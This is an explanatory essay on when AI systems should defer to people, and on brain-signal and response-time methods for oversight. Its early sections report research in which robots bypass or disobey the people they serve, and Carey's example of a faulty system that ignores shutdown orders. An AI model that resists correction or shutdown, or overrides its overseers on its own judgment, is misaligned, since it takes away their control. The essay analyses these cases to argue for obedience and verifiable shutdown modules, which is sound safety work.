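If the assistant always asks but can't tell her which code it has, she does best to refuse on version 1 and agree on version 2, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code, which can cause a crash. So an assistant can do better by sometimes bypassing the person it serves, even if it shares her goals and she is perfectly rational.

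If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would be 2. The average would also be 2 if she told the assistant which version her computer ran and it made every decision. Garber and colleagues prove this in general: when one side can share everything it has observed, the other can make every decision without any loss. A brain sensor gives the system information about the person, which leaves less reason to ask her. Clearly explaining to her what the system has found strengthens the case for letting her decide.

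However, withholding brain data from the system might not make it defer more. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the assistant less information, or the person more, can make the assistant defer less.

### When the system's model of the person is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares robots that always obey with robots that infer what a person values from her orders and act on those inferences. If the second kind of robot has a correct model of her, it does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and better if she sometimes gives a mistaken order. It can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying her.

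The result changes when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations, when Milli and colleagues left some of the features the person cared about out of the model, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot obeyed more than it would have with a correct model, but still did better in the long run than one that always obeyed. Misjudging how often the person made mistakes didn't affect one common type of robot, which infers the values that make the person's past orders most likely.

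Suppose a system's model of a reviewer's preferences includes length and politeness but not accuracy. She rejects a short, polite answer because it contains a false date. The model can't explain her decision, so the system classifies it as a mistake. An EEG recording of her displeasure might lead the system to classify the rejection as intentional, but it wouldn't reveal that the date was the reason, which she could explain if asked.

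Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should obey at first, for example for the first ten orders, and check how well its model explains each order separately. If the model often fails to explain them, the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that such a check can rely on the faulty model it is supposed to test. If the system can't tell a good action from a bad one, it will rate its predictions of her as perfect while doing the opposite of what she ordered.

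Carey gives an example in which a single programming error makes the average result negative. In one game, a safe action gains 1, while a risky one either gains 2 or loses 50, with equal probability, depending on what the person values. One system in ten has a plus sign where a minus sign should be, so it expects the risky action to gain either 2 or 54. It takes the risky action whatever the person says, and ignores an order to shut down. In 5% of games, the system has this error and the risky action loses 50, which adds up to an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since no game can gain more than 2, the average result is negative however well the person gives orders.

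If the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, she can ask for the safe action and shut down any system that disobeys. The average result is then 0.9. But the faulty system may find a way to avoid situations where the order works, which would bring back the losses. Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system has serious errors. The system should also have no incentive to remove the module.

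*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes another approach, by Nayebi, that uses a strict order of priorities and doesn't require the system to be uncertain about people's preferences. With either approach, a better brain decoder wouldn't give the system a reason to stop deferring.

### Orders to stop and orders to continue

How much a system relies on a person's stated judgment shouldn't depend only on how well that judgment predicts what she wants. Her instruction also has authority, and following it protects her from errors in the system's model of her. Both reasons hold even when the decoder usually infers her preferences correctly.

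The case for letting a stated judgment overrule an inferred preference is particularly strong when the judgment is an order to stop. Suppose a reviewer presses an AI system's stop button, but her EEG shows no sign of concern and the system estimates a 95% chance that she pressed it by accident. If stopping needlessly does 1 unit of harm and continuing against her real wishes does 100, the expected harm is 5 units for ignoring the order and 0.95 for obeying it. The 95% estimate may also come from the same faulty decoder that makes her intervention necessary. The system should stop first and then ask whether she meant it.

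An order to continue needs different treatment, because a pause usually does little harm. If an overseer approves an answer while her EEG shows an error response, the system can hold the answer briefly and show her the suspect sentence. If she confirms her approval, the system should send the answer unless there is an independent reason to withhold it, such as harm to someone else. An involuntary signal can justify a delay, but it shouldn't reverse her decision after she has reconsidered it. When even a delay is dangerous, designers have to agree on a safe response beforehand. For example, a car that receives a stop signal on a motorway should pull over rather than brake in its lane.

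The toddler is an exception, and so is the child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual control in an example by Milli and colleagues. Neither has the competence or the authority to take over. But designers should set this limit in advance, using facts such as age or whether someone has a licence. If the car could decide from its own running estimate that an adult owner was being irrational, it could treat any order that conflicted with its plan as a mistake. *The Veto Variable* cites Carey for the same concern, that a system with a wrong estimate of a person's rationality can resist correction even within a framework meant to prevent such resistance.

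### Robots that read errors and gestures

Two experiments with the same kind of robot show the difference between using a brain signal to make a decision and using it to request one. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues used EEG alone to correct the robot. A light showed the participant which of two objects was correct. The robot, Baxter, then moved its arm sideways towards one of them, choosing correctly 70% of the time. A decoder analysed the next 0.8 seconds of the participant's EEG and produced a result within another 30 milliseconds. If it detected an error response, the robot switched to the other object.

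The researchers reported data from four people who controlled the robot this way. They excluded a fifth, who had been in a meditative state during the task. Decoders they later trained on each whole session reached 64% accuracy, compared with 56% for chance. Accuracy was lower during the live experiment.

With only two objects, the robot ends up at the correct one exactly when the decoder is right. The robot's own first choice was right 70% of the time, so obeying a decoder with 64% accuracy would have made it less successful than ignoring the EEG. The EEG did contain information, but not enough to justify obeying it every time.

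More encouragingly, when the robot in the experiment misread someone's brain signal and moved to the wrong object, it often triggered a second error response, about twice as large on average as the first. In later analysis, a decoder recognised these second responses with 74% accuracy, compared with 58% for chance. A system could use them to detect that it had misread the person. But the second response is also involuntary, so the person still can't use it to say what she wants.

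In *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals*, DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues added a deliberate channel, hand gestures. Seven people supervised the robot Baxter as it moved a power drill towards one of three targets on a mock aircraft body. If the decoder detected an error response, the robot stopped and waited. The supervisor then flexed her right hand to the left or right to move through the targets, while electrodes on her forearm recorded the muscle activity. The robot continued after 3.5 seconds without another gesture. She could interrupt it with a gesture at any time, even if the decoder had detected no error response.

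The robot's first choice was correct in 69.5% of trials, and its final choice in 97.3%. Neither decoder was trained on data from the person using it. The gesture decoder detected 85% of movements to the right and 66% of those to the left, but the user could repeat a movement it missed. It falsely detected only 17 gestures in about five hours.

These results support the combined design, but they don't show how much the EEG contributed. The supervisors could have corrected every mistake with gestures alone, and the experiment had no gestures-only condition for comparison. Corrections added an average of 8.2 seconds to a trial when the decoder detected an error response, and 5.6 seconds when it detected nothing and the supervisor interrupted on her own. The EEG might still help by stopping the arm before the supervisor has time to move, or when her attention starts to drift.

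Both experiments also made the decoder's task easier. A switch on the robot's arm marked exactly when the arm started to move, so the decoder could check for a response at the right time. *EEG and EMG dataset for the detection of errors* (2023) notes that detecting errors without such a marker often produces many false positives, because the decoder has to monitor the signal for so long. A reviewer's brain might respond at any sentence. If a decoder checks each of 20 sentences in a correct answer and has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it will flag 64% of correct answers at least once. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* reviewed 13 articles on using error responses in work with robots and found that all of them described laboratory studies.

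### Images that return for a second look

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded a threat-detection system that used brain responses outdoors. A 120-megapixel camera scanned a wide area, and a computer picked out possible threats. A soldier then viewed these images at about ten per second while an EEG cap recorded her P300, the brain's recognition response. According to The Verge Today's *Darpa brainwave threat detection*, the images that triggered a P300 went back to her, and she could examine them properly and point out any threats.

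*DARPA Announces Success of Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS)* (2011), from HRL, the laboratory that developed the system, reports that the system recognised more than 90% of targets in tests in Arizona, Hawaii and Virginia. Engadget reports that without the soldier and the EEG, the computer produced 810 false alarms in an hour with 2,304 threat events. The Verge Today puts the figure at five an hour with the soldier and the EEG.

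This comparison can't separate the EEG's contribution from the benefit of having a person look at the images. Still, the task suits an involuntary signal unusually well. At ten images per second, nobody can press a button for each one. The operator is looking for threats, so a P300 is fairly likely to mean she has seen a possible one. The signal also only selects images for her to examine, and her considered judgment settles what they show.

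### A thousand outputs, twenty of them flawed

A developer could use the same approach to check an AI model's work. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and a brain-based alarm has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It flags 16 of the flawed outputs (80%) and 196 of the 980 good ones (20%), so only 16 of its 212 flags, or about 7.5%, are correct.

If the developer rejects every flagged output, the system discards 196 good outputs to remove 16 bad ones, and it misses the other four bad ones. If a person who always recognises a flaw carefully checks each flagged output instead, the developer finds 80% of the flaws by checking 21% of the outputs. The flags are equally accurate in both cases, but with the check, a false alarm takes a few minutes of the checker's time and the good output is kept.

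With 67% sensitivity and specificity, which is closer to what several of the decoders achieved, the alarm flags about 337 outputs, and only 13 of them are flawed. That is far too inaccurate to treat as a verdict, but using the alarm to decide what to review would still find 67% of the flaws while checking only 34% of the outputs.

These percentages don't account for the time spent reading, which is easy to overlook in the robot experiments. The alarm works only if somebody wearing a cap has already read all 1,000 outputs. Suppose a quick reading takes 30 seconds and a careful check takes five minutes.

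| Approach | Reading and checking time | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything carefully | 83 hours | 20 |
| Quick reading with an 80% alarm | 26 hours | 16 |
| Check outputs at random for the same time | 26 hours | about 6 |
| Quick reading with a 67% alarm | 36 hours | about 13 |
| Check outputs at random for the same time | 36 hours | about 9 |

Even the weaker alarm does better than random checks. A harder test is to compare it with a "check this" button that the reader presses during the quick reading. The EEG is worth using only if it finds flaws that she wouldn't have flagged herself.

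The developer also doesn't need brain signals to choose which outputs people check. *The Oversight Game* treats how to use limited human oversight as a separate problem from learning what people want. An alarm can help direct oversight even if it is useless for learning what people want, because it only has to suggest where a person should look.

### What a slow answer says about a choice

A developer can also combine a stated choice with a behavioural signal, the time the person took to make it. People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem almost equal.

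Psychologists often describe such choices with the drift-diffusion model. Imagine a point that starts at 0 and moves as the person considers answers A and B. On average it moves at speed $v$, which is positive if she prefers A, but random noise pushes it back and forth. She chooses A when the point reaches $+a$ and B when it reaches $-a$. A larger $a$ means that she needs more evidence before deciding. With the noise set to a standard size, the chance that she picks A and her average decision time are

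$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

where $\tanh$ is a function that rises towards 1 as $av$ grows. The formula for her choice is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a score gap of $2av$. The response time adds information about how large that gap is.

| Strength of preference ($v$, with $a = 1$) | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
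| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

The last two preferences are very hard to tell apart by her choices. Even with a strength of 2, she has a 40% chance of picking A in all 50 comparisons. But her average decision time is nearly twice as long as with a strength of 4. As preferences get stronger, the exceptions that would reveal their exact strength become exponentially rarer, while her average decision time shrinks only in proportion to $1/v$.

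A developer can estimate preference strength by counting each choice of A as $+1$ and each choice of B as $-1$, then dividing the average of these numbers by the average decision time. The average of the choices is $\tanh(av)$, so the result is $v/a$. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses response times in systems that learn a person's preferences by choosing which options to offer her. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) develops loss functions (the penalties that training tries to reduce) for learning from response times.

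Used this way, response time doesn't overrule the person's stated judgment, because her choices determine which answer scores higher and the timing affects only the size of the gap. If the timing is misleading, the system misjudges the strength of her preference but doesn't reverse it.

An estimate based on response time can still be badly misleading. The formulas describe only the time spent deciding, but the measured response time also includes reading the answers and moving a hand. For two long answers, reading might take a minute and vary by many seconds, which could hide a half-second difference in decision time. The estimate $v/a$ also doubles if a reviewer becomes half as cautious, so a tired reviewer who approves everything instantly would seem to hold very strong opinions. A developer would have to estimate each reviewer's reading speed and caution separately, and discard choices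 made too fast for the reviewer to have read the text.

### When reviewers stop believing the alarm

A design that asks a person to reconsider depends on her doing so. With the 80% alarm, she would check about 12 good outputs for every flawed one, and with the 67% alarm, about 24. After a morning of false alarms, she may start to confirm her first judgment without looking again. If this led her to miss half the flaws that the 80% alarm flagged, she would find eight instead of 16, but the log would still record all 212 flags as reviewed.

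A less sensitive alarm would reduce her workload but miss more flaws. A developer could instead pass flagged outputs to a second reviewer, who has no earlier verdict to defend, or mix in outputs with known flaws to check whether people still notice them. The developer should also check some unflagged outputs at random. Otherwise reviewers may come to treat the absence of an alarm as proof that an answer is correct.

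An alarm based on the reviewer's own brain is also likely to miss more flaws as she gets tired, because error responses shrink when people stop paying attention. Her own judgment gets worse at the same time, so a developer should measure the alarm's accuracy at the end of long shifts as well as in short experiments with alert volunteers.

### Who sets the threshold

A decoder usually produces a number, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Suppose that, for the alarm with 80% sensitivity and specificity, the readings for good and flawed outputs follow bell curves of equal width. The developer can then get very different results from the same decoder by moving the threshold.

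| Aim | Flawed outputs flagged (of 20) | Good outputs flagged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Catch 95% of flaws | 19 | about 475 |
| Balance the two errors | 16 | 196 |
| Flag only 5% of good outputs | about 10 | 49 |

The most sensitive threshold finds three more flaws than the balanced one but requires 282 more checks. At five minutes per check, that is nearly eight hours of work for each extra flaw. This might be reasonable for medical advice, but probably not for restaurant recommendations. The EEG can't measure how much a missed flaw matters, so whoever sets the threshold has to make that judgment for everyone affected by it.

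The robot researchers also chose how to weigh missed errors against false alarms. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues weighted missed errors at 0.7 and false alarms at 0.3, because a missed error could break a process or injure someone. But when their robot detected an error response, it switched to the other object, so a false alarm turned a correct choice into a wrong one and did as much damage as a miss. Their weights would make sense for a robot that stopped instead. DelPreto and colleagues weighted the two errors equally, even though a false alarm in their design only made the robot wait.

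A company could set the threshold to serve its own interests. A manager who wants the queue cleared could raise it, which would remove most of the alarms while the company still advertised that it monitors reviewers' brains for signs of error. The reviewers would probably not notice, because they don't know which of their responses the decoder discarded. The company could reduce this risk by publishing the threshold with its rates of missed flaws and false alarms, and by letting reviewers and outside auditors challenge it.

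Reviewers also need a way to object that doesn't pass through the decoder. In the drilling experiment, the supervisor could stop the robot with a hand gesture whether or not the EEG had crossed its threshold. The gesture would have worked even if someone had set that threshold too high for the EEG to ever trigger an alarm.
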